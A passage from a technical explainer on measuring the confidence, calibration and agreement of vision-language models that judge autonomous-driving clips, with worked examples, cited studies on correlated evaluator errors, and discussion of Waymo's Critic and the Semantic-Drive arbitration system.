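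Showing the models only the part of the clip with the event helped less. In a test on 823 clips in which the event took up less than half of the running time, GPT-5's average across the five prompts rose from 34.4% to 38.2%. This suggests that finding the right moment wasn't its main difficulty.

Developers can run a similar check on a driving evaluator by removing the frames, or replacing them with frames from another clip, and measuring its agreement with people again. If the agreement barely changes, the evaluator is basing its verdicts on other information. The model in *DriveCritic*, for example, receives the car's speed and some rule-based scores along with the images, so it might be able to choose between two plans without using the images.

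## Measuring how sure an evaluator is

An evaluator that agrees with people on 85% of clips is wrong on the other 15%, and the developer would like to know which ones. A confidence number for each verdict can help if it tends to be lower on wrong verdicts than on right ones. Developers can get this number in several ways, which can give very different results for the same clip.

### Where the number comes from

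Asking the evaluator to give a confidence score with its verdict, say from 0 to 10, takes the least compute of any method because it adds only a few words to a single run. But the model generates the score as it generates any other text, so the score isn't guaranteed to match how often the model is right.

A developer can also use the probability of the answer token. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compute a probability for every possible next token. If the verdict is a single token, such as "pass" or "fail", one run gives both probabilities. This method needs a model that exposes its token probabilities, and it suits short answers best. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) point out in *Calibrating LLM Judges* that single-token methods don't work for evaluators that write out their reasoning first.

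Repeated sampling works with any model. The developer runs the same prompt several times with some randomness and counts the verdicts, so eight passes out of ten give a confidence of 0.8. Radharapu and colleagues estimate that this usually takes 10 to 20 times as much compute as a single run, which is a lot for a fleet with millions of clips.

Rewording the prompt shows whether the verdict depends on how the question is phrased. This requires one run per wording, and someone has to check that the wordings all mean the same thing.

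Changing the frames or cameras shows whether the verdict depends on a particular view. The developer has to prepare each version of the video and run the model on it. The results need careful interpretation, because leaving out a camera can remove evidence. If only the side camera shows the van's door opening, a good evaluator should change its verdict when that camera is left out.

Some methods need many more model runs. In *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024) had a model argue for each possible answer in turn, then measured whether it still preferred the same answer when given the arguments for the others. With n possible answers, this takes n + n² runs, which is 6 for a pass-or-fail verdict, 30 for a score from 1 to 5 and 110 for ten scenario categories.

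### Entropy and its two parts

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all possible answers)

Entropy is measured in bits. A verdict of 100% pass has an entropy of 0, and a verdict split 50/50 between pass and fail has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two possible answers. With ten possible answers, the maximum is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

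If the developer has several runs for the same clip, each with its own probabilities, the total uncertainty is the entropy of their average. It splits into two parts:

total uncertainty = average entropy of the single runs + remainder

The remainder is the extra uncertainty that arises because the runs differ from one another. Here are four invented cases with eight runs each:

| What the eight runs give | Total (bits) | Average of single runs | Remainder |
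|---|---|---|---|
| All eight: 50% pass, 50% fail | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Four certain of pass, four certain of fail | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Four at 90% pass, four at 10% pass | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| All eight certain of pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three cases have the same average, 50/50, and therefore the same total uncertainty. In the first, every run is undecided and the runs all agree. In the second, no run is undecided, and all the uncertainty comes from disagreement between runs.

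Researchers usually call the first part aleatoric uncertainty, meaning ambiguity in the clip itself, and the remainder epistemic uncertainty, meaning gaps in what the model has learned. On this reading, a high first part suggests that people would also find the clip hard to judge, and a high remainder suggests that the model needs more training.

The split works only if the developer records each run's full probabilities. Suppose an evaluator gives a clip a 50/50 chance of pass or fail in every run, but the developer records only one sampled verdict per run. Each recorded verdict is treated as a certain pass or a certain fail, so the average entropy is 0. The evaluator then appears to be certain in each run but to disagree between runs, when it was actually unsure in every run.

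### Why the split depends on what was varied

The remainder measures only the effect of what the developer changes between runs. For example, an evaluator given all the camera views in a clip of the car passing the van might return 50/50 for all eight wordings of the question, for a remainder of 0. If the developer instead keeps the wording fixed and changes the cameras, the same evaluator might return a pass with full confidence from the front views of the same clip and a fail with full confidence from the side views, for a remainder of 1.

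Changing what varies between runs can even swap the meanings of the two parts. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) kept the model fixed and varied the question by adding a different clarification each time. Each clarification of "Who is the president of this country?" named a country. The answers differed because the question was ambiguous, so the remainder measured ambiguity, and the average entropy of the single runs came closer to measuring what the model didn't know.

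The advice to collect more training data when the remainder is high can also be wrong. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small mathematical example that is easy to apply to driving. Suppose an evaluator was trained only on clips from a city without trams, and is uncertain whether cars in a second city may overtake a stopped tram. This uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, but a million more clips from the first city would not reduce it. Only data from elsewhere can, and one correctly labelled clip from the second city could be enough to settle the question.

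Young also showed that disagreement among separately trained copies of a model can shrink to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same, because the copies all learn to give the same answer. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) had already questioned whether the two parts measure what their names suggest and whether they should add up to a total. A developer is therefore better off naming the remainder after its source, such as "sensitivity to wording", than calling it the model's ignorance.

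### Three VLMs on 50 Waymo clips

In April 2026, vionwinnie applied most of these methods to the three VLMs that sorted Waymo clips into ten scenario categories. The models were NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason 2 with 2 billion parameters, Molmo2 with 8 billion and Video-LLaVA with 7 billion. The test set had five clips from each category. Each model received all eight camera views tiled into one video, with a prompt that listed the categories.

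Cosmos initially scored 62% and Video-LLaVA 70%, but vionwinnie then noticed that the rendering software had printed the category in a title bar on every frame, so the models could read the answer. Without the title bar, Cosmos fell to 20% and Video-LLaVA to 10%, the score expected from random guessing. A check of the filenames and video metadata found no other leak. All figures below come from the videos without the title bar.

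Video-LLaVA answered "Intersections" for all 50 clips, so it was right only on the five intersection clips. Molmo2 chose "Intersections" 32 times, "Multi-Lane Maneuvers" 17 times and "Cyclist" once.

To measure confidence, vionwinnie gave each category a letter from A to J, asked for one letter and read the probabilities of all ten.

| | Cosmos-Reason 2 | Molmo2 | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of 50 | 10 (20%) | 7 (14%) | 5 (10%) |
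| Average probability of the top category | 57% | 72% | 95% |
| Average entropy when right (bits) | 1.44 | 1.35 | 0.35 |
| Average entropy when wrong (bits) | 1.77 | 1.19 | 0.38 |
| Difference | +0.33 | −0.17 | +0.03 |

Cosmos had higher entropy on its wrong answers, as a useful confidence signal should. Molmo2 had lower entropy on its wrong answers, so a developer who trusted its surest answers would have kept more of the mistakes. Video-LLaVA's entropy was almost the same whether it was right or wrong. Its top category had an average probability of 95% but was right only 10% of the time.

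vionwinnie considers Cosmos calibrated well enough to help choose clips for review. That seems generous, because its top category had an average probability of 57% but was right 20% of the time. At best, its entropy is useful for ranking clips.

The sample is also far too small to establish even that. The averages for right answers come from ten, seven and five clips, and the post gives no confidence intervals. Lowering the entropy of one of Molmo2's seven right answers by 1.2 bits would erase the difference between its right and wrong answers. The accuracies are uncertain too, because random guessing would get at least seven of the 50 right about 23% of the time, and at least ten about 2.5% of the time.

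#### Sampling and rewording

When each clip was run ten times at a low temperature, Cosmos and Molmo2 each gave the same answer all ten times on 31 of the 50 clips, but Video-LLaVA did so on only eight. It is odd that Video-LLaVA varied most, because it also had the highest token probabilities. The question format may explain this, since the models were asked for the category's name in the sampled runs and for a letter in the probability test. If so, confidence measured in one format may not hold in another.

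The last test used eight wordings of the multiple-choice question and recorded full probabilities for each, so uncertainty within each wording could be properly separated from uncertainty due to differences between wordings. Total uncertainty averaged 2.15 bits for Cosmos, 1.59 for Molmo2 and 0.41 for Video-LLaVA. Differences between wordings accounted for only 0.09, 0.14 and 0.02 bits respectively, or between 4% and 9% of the total, and this part did not help tell right answers from wrong ones.

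The average entropy of the single runs was again higher on Cosmos's wrong answers than on its right ones, by 0.24 bits. It was also higher on Molmo2's wrong answers, by 0.11 bits, though with one wording it had been lower. With so few right answers, either difference could be due to chance.

A small remainder here means the models were insensitive to wording, not that they understood the clips. Video-LLaVA answered consistently across all eight wordings and was nearly always wrong. Varying the frames or cameras, which the test didn't do, might have had a much larger effect on clips where the cyclist appears only in the rear views.

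### Calibration error

Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how well an evaluator's confidence matches its accuracy. To calculate it, the developer sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the verdicts.

Suppose people check 100 verdicts. The evaluator gave 60 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those, or 75%, were right. It gave the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 22 of those, or 55%, were right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so

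calibration error = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11

or 11 percentage points.

A low calibration error doesn't make the confidence useful for finding mistakes. This evaluator was right on 67 of the 100 clips. If it had given every clip a confidence of 0.67, its calibration error would be zero, but the developer couldn't tell which 33 verdicts to check. AUC, the ranking measure from the DriveJudge test, can detect this problem because here it measures how often a wrong verdict has a higher uncertainty than a right one, with 50 again meaning chance.

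### Evaluators are usually overconfident

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on choosing the better answer in 350 pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. When the models stated their own confidence, calibration error ranged from 12 points for Qwen3-235B, the most accurate model, to 74 for Mistral-Nemo, the least accurate. GPT-4o was right on about half of the pairs and had an error of 39 points. Its error rose to 45 when confidence was measured from token probabilities, and to 47 when it was measured from ten samples, the method that takes the most computation.

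Repeated sampling can fail in this way because a model that makes the same mistake every time is unanimous. Radharapu and colleagues found something similar, and also tried a probe, a simple linear model that predicts from the evaluator's internal activations whether its verdict is right. They trained the probe on labelled verdicts from a dataset called PPE. These are the calibration errors, in percentage points, for one of their evaluators, Llama 70B:

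| Source of confidence | PPE, correctness | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 13.1 | 14.5 | 4.5 |
| Majority of ten samples | 20.2 | 22.4 | 4.1 |
| Probe | 2.5 | 7.7 | 6.7 |

The probe did best on PPE and on JudgeBench, which it hadn't seen in training. On RewardBench, where the evaluators were right more often, its confidence estimates were too low, and it did worse than asking the evaluators how sure they were. It also needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

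Both studies tested evaluators of text. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested three VLMs that scored answers to 14 kinds of visual task from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash put more than 99% of its probability on a single score for 83% of the answers, but its score matched the human score only 32% of the time. Some of the mismatch may be noise in the human scores, since only one annotator scored each answer. Even so, 30% of Gemini's scores differed from the human score by two points or more.

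### Driving questions and bad camera images

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five VLMs with up to 10 billion parameters on questions about road scenes, using clean images and the same images with artificial glare, fog, motion blur or a partly covered lens. The results below are for clean images and images with glare on 1,117 questions based on nuScenes, with calibration error in percentage points.

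| Model | Accuracy (%), clean → glare | Calibration error, clean → glare | AUC, clean → glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 → 29.5 | 49.5 → 63.4 | 67.0 → 60.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 → 29.8 | 54.7 → 63.3 | 63.5 → 55.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 → 37.2 | 29.5 → 40.4 | 64.7 → 52.1 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 → 36.4 | 23.8 → 22.0 | 61.6 → 54.9 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 50.0 → 45.1 | 19.1 → 21.9 | 51.7 → 55.2 |

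Glare made Qwen and Gemma much less accurate, and their calibration errors rose by about as much as their accuracy fell. This suggests that their confidence hardly dropped in glare. Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model, had the best accuracy and calibration on clean images, but its uncertainty barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

The AUC figures use a different uncertainty score from the calibration figures. This score combines entropy with a measure of how much the important parts of the image contribute to the answer, which should help to identify models that answer without using the image. Even with this score, no model reached an AUC above 67, and none exceeded 57.3 on a second set of 1,000 questions from French driving theory tests. The models were answering questions rather than judging driving, but an evaluator that judges driving from video would also have to deal with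 low sun and dirty lenses.

### Recalibrating on labelled clips

If people have labelled enough verdicts, the developer can correct the confidence numbers. In the example with 100 verdicts, the simplest correction is to replace 0.9 with 0.75 and 0.6 with 0.55. Three common methods do this more smoothly:

- Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each confidence by one fitted number. With a temperature of 2, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.70 becomes 0.60.
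- Platt scaling fits a slope and an intercept to the log-odds, so it can also shift all the numbers up or down.
- Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never decrease. It is the most flexible and generally needs the most labels.

The developer should fit the correction on one set of labelled clips and test it on another.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) notes that temperature scaling leaves the order of the verdicts unchanged. It can therefore lower the calibration error but can't change the AUC. Recalibration could bring Video-LLaVA's 95% confidence down to about 10%, which would match its five correct answers out of 50, but it still wouldn't show which five were right.

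Sometimes a model's stated confidences contain too little information to correct. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) describes an attempt to recalibrate MedGemma, a medical VLM, on 8,003 images of bowel tissue. The model never stated a confidence below 0.90, whether it was right or wrong. The fitted temperature reached 200, which squeezes every confidence into the range from 50% to 52%, so the best correction was in effect to ignore what the model had stated.

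#### Training a model to state better numbers

Developers can also train the model itself to be better calibrated. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning cut the calibration error of Qwen3-VL models from 42.1 to 9.8 points across 13 benchmarks.

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) then examined what the trained model's confidence depends on by replacing parts of its written reasoning and measuring how much its stated confidence changed. Replacing the description of the image made almost no difference in about 40% of comparisons for the original 4-billion-parameter model, and in 82% to 90% for the trained one. Hiding all of the reasoning did not lower confidence either, and confidence was higher than when three-quarters of the reasoning was hidden.

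Confidence also didn't reliably fall when the model wrote something like "wait" or "let me recheck". The original model's confidence moved by no more than 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, after 78.5% of such remarks. A driving evaluator with this flaw could write that it can't tell whether the van's door is open, yet pass the clip and state a confidence of 9 out of 10.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can achieve a low calibration error by learning how often it is right on easy and hard questions, without checking its work on each one. A confidence score learned this way might still help a developer find difficult kinds of clip, but it wouldn't reveal an easy clip that the evaluator had misread. Most of these experiments used mathematical questions and small models, so the effect could be weaker for driving.

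### Building a conformal interval

The DiffuJudge-AV project calculated its intervals with split-conformal prediction, which relies on an evaluator's past errors rather than its own confidence. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method for evaluators that give ratings.

Suppose a developer wants intervals that contain the human score at least 80% of the time. People score nine clips from 1 to 5, and the evaluator scores the same clips. None of these clips were used to train or tune the evaluator.

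| Clip | Human score | Evaluator's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 2 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

1. Sort the errors from smallest to largest, as in the table.
2. Multiply the number of clips plus one by the target: (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. If the result isn't a whole number, round it up.
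3. Take the eighth error, which is 1.2.
4. Add and subtract it from each new score. A new clip with a score of 3.4 gets an interval from 2.2 to 4.6.
5. If people give only whole scores, keep the whole numbers inside the interval, here 3 and 4.

If a score of 2 or less is a failure, this interval rules out failure. At a target of 90%, the developer has to use the ninth error, 1.6. The interval then runs from 1.8 to 5.0, so it no longer rules out failure. A target of 95% would require a tenth error, so nine clips aren't enough to give a useful interval at that level.

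The method works because the new clip is one of ten similar clips, and its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. The chance that its error is among the eight smallest is therefore at least 8 in 10. This holds however bad the evaluator is, but a bad evaluator gets wide intervals, like those in the DiffuJudge-AV project, which span 3.5 to 4.5 points.

More refined versions use the token probabilities to make the interval wider for some items than for others. In Kumar and colleagues' test, Gemini was overconfident but still got the narrowest intervals of the three VLMs, averaging 2.85 points, because the relative probabilities of the five scores still contained some information. Interval width also depends on label quality. Intervals for LLaVA-Critic, another of the three, averaged 3.05 points on the mixed tasks with one annotator each, but only 0.68 points on a captioning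 task with several annotators per item.

The refined versions can also miss their target when labels are scarce. Sheng and colleagues tested one on four reasoning datasets of about 200 items each, using half of the items for calibration. With GPT-4o mini as the evaluator and a target of 90%, the intervals contained the human score only 84% to 86% of the time. A developer should therefore measure interval coverage on labelled clips not used for calibration.

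### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee of 80% or 90% coverage applies to the average over all clips, so coverage can be lower for a particular kind of clip. If 2% of clips are failures, the intervals could miss the human score on every failure and still reach 90% overall. In the invented example, the two largest errors are on badly driven clips that the evaluator scored too high. Kumar and colleagues found the same tendency in all three of their VLMs. LLaVA-Critic scored the worst answers 1.73 points too high on average, and coverage on the worst answers fell to 88.9%, below the 90% target.

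One remedy is to group the clips, for example by scenario category, and keep a separate list of errors for each group. When Kumar and colleagues did this for easy, medium and hard tasks, the intervals for easy tasks became 17% narrower and coverage on hard tasks rose from 96.7% to 98.2%. Every group needs its own labelled clips. The developer must also be able to assign a new clip to a group without knowing its human score, which is possible for a group such as "cyclists" but not for "failures".

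The calculation also assumes that the labelled clips and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that any of them could just as well have been the new one. Clips from the same drive break this assumption because they share the weather, the streets and often the same mistake. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) uses conformal prediction to set a lower limit on a car's clearance. To deal with this problem, it treats each drive session as one unit and uses the session's largest error. Under this method, 500 clips from ten drives count as ten examples.

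The guarantee can fail in a new city, where the evaluator may misread the local lane markings and make much larger errors than those on the list. It can also fail with a new version of the driving software, which might pass parked vans more closely than the old version did, at distances the evaluator judges less accurately. If the evaluator's own model or prompt changes, the old errors are no longer relevant.

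Rare scenarios are a problem even if nothing changes. If one clip in 10,000 shows a fallen motorcyclist, a list of 500 labelled clips probably has none, and the intervals could be wrong on every fallen motorcyclist clip without noticeably lowering the average. Deliberately picking out unusual clips causes a similar problem, because a list of random clips doesn't represent them.

In all of these cases the interval still has the same width and the same stated 90% level. To find out whether the 90% still holds, the developer has to have people score a fresh sample from the new city, the new software or the rare scenario, and count how often the intervals contain their scores.

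## What disagreement between evaluators shows

If an evaluator makes a mistake with full confidence every time, its confidence won't reveal the mistake. A second evaluator may disagree about the same clip, which is a sign that the clip needs checking.

### Query by committee

Machine-learning researchers used disagreement this way long before VLMs existed. In *Query by committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) proposed training several models on the same labelled examples, then asking for a label on the new example the models disagree about most.

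Suppose a developer wants to learn how much room a car must leave beside a parked van. People have accepted a gap of 1.2 metres and rejected one of 0.4 metres. One model puts the limit at 0.6 metres and another at 1.0, and both fit the labels so far. They differ only on gaps between 0.6 and 1.0 metres. A label for a gap of 0.8 metres will rule out one of the models and halve the range in which the limit can lie. Seung and colleagues analysed two simple problems, one of them much like this example, and found that in both the error fell exponentially as labels were added.

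The version in *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011) suits a fleet because it takes unlabelled examples as they arrive and decides whether each one should be labelled. In *Robusto-2* (2026), Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues used the same principle to choose driving clips. They asked several VLMs 20 questions about each of 200 five-second clips, measured how widely the answers differed, and kept 20 clips with especially varied answers.

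The method depends on conditions that driving often doesn't meet. *Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains* (2013) notes that the original version assumed noise-free labels. If careful drivers disagree about a 0.8-metre gap, one person's label could rule out the better model. *Active Learning in Physics* (2023) adds that a committee of nearly random models chooses no better than chance, and that a committee of wrong models can do worse. The three VLMs that sorted Waymo clips into ten categories would therefore make a poor committee for that task.

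### Causes and remedies

In query by committee, the models differ because the labels leave the answer open. Evaluators from different developers can disagree for several other reasons, and the remedy depends on the cause. Here is how each cause might look in the clip of the car passing a van:

| Cause | In the van clip | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scene | The video doesn't show whether someone is about to open the door | Have several people label the clip and record how they split |
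| Different evidence | Only one evaluator receives the side camera | Give both the same inputs and run them again |
| Different standards | Both estimate a gap of 60 centimetres, but only one accepts it | Decide on a minimum gap and put it in both prompts |
| Error by one evaluator | One estimates the gap as 1.5 metres | Check against lidar, then retrain or replace that evaluator |

A developer can't tell from the verdicts alone why the evaluators disagree, so the developer should ask each evaluator for the facts behind its verdict, such as the size of the gap. Repeating each run also helps, because some of the difference may be random variation within one evaluator.

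Retraining an evaluator on one person's label for an ambiguous clip teaches it an arbitrary answer and can make its scoring worse. Collecting more labels doesn't settle a difference in standards, because someone still has to decide how much room a car should leave.

A developer who compares models at their usual settings can easily overlook that the models are seeing different evidence. In Robusto-2, the two Gemini models received one frame per second, while most of the open models received many more. Agreement between the Gemini models averaged 0.90 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.34 among the open models. But the groups also differed in temperature and in the models themselves, so the study can't show how much the number of frames mattered.

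Two evaluators given the same images may not both use them. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) examined why two VLMs gave wrong answers about the colour, material or shape of objects. They estimate that in 84% of one model's errors and 70% of the other's, the model had encoded the necessary visual evidence but failed to use it. Adding another camera may not help with errors of this kind.

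### When a rule and a VLM disagree

A rule-based metric and a VLM usually fail for different reasons, so it matters which of them failed the clip.

If a clip fails the rule but the VLM passes it, the car may have had a good reason to break the rule, as with the stopped van, or the VLM may have misjudged a distance. Waymo says that in its experience VLMs don't have enough spatial awareness on their own. *Semantic-Drive* (Guillen-Perez, 2025), which describes a system for finding rare driving scenes, gives the example of a dumpster blocking the whole lane. The system recognised the dumpster and the need to stop, but initially rated the risk at only 3 out of 10. Accurate position data can settle a question like this.

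If the rule passes the clip and the VLM fails it, the clip may show a problem the rule doesn't represent. For example, a car could keep its lane and a safe distance while driving past a police officer who is signalling it to stop. Guillen-Perez calls searches based only on object positions "semantically blind", because they miss things like construction signs and where a pedestrian is looking. The VLM may instead have invented a hazard, which a person can usually check by watching the video.

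Averaging the two scores would hide their disagreement. A clip with a collision score of 0 and a VLM score of 1 averages 0.5, the same as a clip that scores 0.5 on both.

A rule and a VLM can still make the same mistake if they share an input. If the tracking software misses a pedestrian, the rule has no pedestrian to check. An overhead map drawn from the same tracks will also lack the pedestrian, which could mislead a VLM that relies on the map.

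### Why agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

Suppose two evaluators each miss 10% of failures. If their errors are independent, both miss the same failure only 1% of the time. If their errors are correlated, the figure is higher:

chance that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here p is each evaluator's miss rate, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always miss the same failures. With a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, both evaluators miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%, of failures. Out of 1,000 failures, the first evaluator misses 100. The second catches 45 of those, compared with 90 if its errors were independent.

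Several recent studies measured such correlations. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested language models that chose the better of two answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) mostly tested language models on whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer from 100 people. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested VLMs on questions about images, which is the closest of these tasks to judging driving.

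To show what the correlations mean, the researchers convert each group into an equivalent number of independent models. Kohli and Hossain and colleagues use this formula, while Bugaud uses a related one:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

| Study | Models | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Five open models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
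| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Bugaud | 17 VLMs from eight families | 0.67 within families, 0.53 across | 2.9 |

Even when all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some items may be hard for everyone, so Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed on them, but most of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters remained. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

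Choosing models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading models from different companies as between Gemini models. The three models in the table were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across more than 350 models, with more accurate models sharing more of their errors. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

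People's errors seem to be more independent than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

*Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), however, found low correlations between VLMs with different architectures on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open ones. Pairing a strong evaluator with a weaker, different one may therefore add more information than pairing two strong ones.

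None of these studies tested evaluators of driving. They also measured errors of every kind, while the calculation above requires the correlation between missed failures. A developer can measure that correlation on its own clips. If each of two evaluators misses 20 out of 200 human-labelled failures, they should miss about two of the same failures if their errors are independent, or about 11 if the correlation is 0.5. Neither evaluator may choose the clips, as in any test of an evaluator.

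Query by committee looks for cases where its members disagree, so it can't find mistakes that they all share. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three separately trained VLMs reached the same wrong answer with high confidence while ignoring the visual evidence.

### Waymo's shared foundation model

Waymo derives its Driver, Simulator and Critic from one foundation model, which makes shared errors a particular concern. Waymo gives practical reasons for this design, saying that the industry's early approach of using separate models for tasks like detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights becomes impossible to maintain at scale. It says larger models make better use of its data and computing power, and let the data determine what matters in a scene. It also says the foundation model produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads as well as embeddings, and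 that these descriptions make simulation more efficient and give the Critic feedback signals that can be verified.

The Driver and the Critic may misread the same scene. If both inherit a tendency to mistake a fallen motorcyclist for debris, the Driver could pass too close and the Critic could approve. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they used one language model to mark another's answers. The marker accepted wrong answers it would have given itself, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture.

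Waymo acknowledges part of the problem, saying that without a robust Critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework". Its safeguards include a separate system in the car that checks each planned trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. After a drive, the company also uses rider and community feedback, other evaluation methods and expert judgement. When the Critic reviews a log, it has information the Driver lacked, because the log also records what happened next.

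Waymo says the foundation model also generates signals for validating trajectories, so it is unclear how independent the check in the car is. No public measurement shows how often the Driver and the Critic make the same mistake. A useful test would compare the Critic's miss rate on failures that people had traced to a misreading by the Driver with its miss rate on other failures.

### Majority vote or worst score

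A developer with three evaluators could follow the majority or take the worst score, failing a clip if any evaluator fails it. In this invented example, each evaluator misses 10% of failures and wrongly fails 5% of good clips. In the correlated case, all three give the same verdict on a random half of the clips and judge the rest independently, which gives each pair a correlation of 0.5.

| Rule | Missed failures, independent | Missed failures, correlated | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlated |
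|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 6.4% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Worst score | 0.1% | 5.1% | 14.3% | 9.6% |

The worst-score rule catches almost every failure when the evaluators' errors are independent, but when their errors are correlated, it misses only slightly fewer failures than a majority vote and raises more than three times as many false alarms.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't show which one. The developer needs labelled clips to find the best evaluator.

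Bugaud gave each family of VLMs one vote, so that five related models couldn't outvote the rest. On one benchmark, this raised accuracy from 0% to 26% on the questions where the best model was right and the ordinary weighted vote was wrong. It also lowered accuracy on easier questions, because weak families gained influence.

### Semantic-Drive and the arbitrating model

Another option is to have a further model read all the reports and decide. Guillen-Perez built Semantic-Drive this way in December 2025. The system labels scenes and rates their risk from 0 to 10, but it doesn't score the driving. It works in four steps:

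1. An object detector lists what it finds in three front-facing images, including objects it is unsure about.
2. Three VLMs, called "scouts", each receive the images and the list and write a report.
3. A text-only language model, the "judge", reads the reports and writes three candidate records. Its prompt tells it to choose the higher risk when the evidence is ambiguous.
4. A fixed formula picks one record. It rewards objects that the detector also found and heavily penalises any that appear in neither the list nor the reports.

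Guillen-Perez tested the system on 108 hand-picked frames from nuScenes. Precision and recall here apply to scene tags such as "construction".

| Model | Precision | Recall | Average risk error | Seconds per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 0.479 | 0.288 | 3.28 | 11 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.717 | 0.729 | 1.79 | 8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.714 | 0.932 | 1.13 | 32 |
| All three with the judge | 0.712 | 0.966 | 0.68 | About 60 |

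The full system's recall is only slightly higher than Qwen3-VL's. The published figures are consistent with a total of 118 correct tags, of which the full system found 114 and Qwen3-VL found 110. The risk scores improved much more, with the average error falling by 40%.

However, the reference labels may favour the judge. The annotation tool filled in the form with the judge's answer, and the annotator changed it only where it seemed wrong. An annotator who would have rated a scene 5 might easily leave the judge's 6 in place. The risk score is probably the most vulnerable to this, since it has no clearly correct value. The paper also doesn't compare the judge with a majority vote or with taking the highest risk score, so the benefit of arbitration itself is unknown.

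The judge doesn't have access to the images, so it can't identify a hazard that the detector and all three scouts missed. The scouts also share the detector's list, which could lead them to make the same mistake.

#### What the final record leaves out

Arbitration can hide disagreement that would have alerted a reviewer. The judge is instructed to return only the final record, without any reasoning. Suppose three scouts rate the risk of one scene at 2, 3 and 8, and of another at 8, 8 and 8. A cautious judge could return 8 for both, and a reviewer who receives only the final records couldn't tell that two scouts had considered the first scene fairly safe.

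Guillen-Perez writes that the system rejects a rare object or marks it for manual review if only one scout reports it and the detector doesn't find it. But the judge's published prompt contains no such instruction.

Details can be lost even without a conflict. In one scene, the system correctly identified a wheelchair user in its reasoning but entered "cyclist" in the final record because the fixed list of categories had no better match. A developer can avoid much of this loss by storing every evaluator's verdict, inputs and reasons alongside the final verdict.

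### How far people disagree

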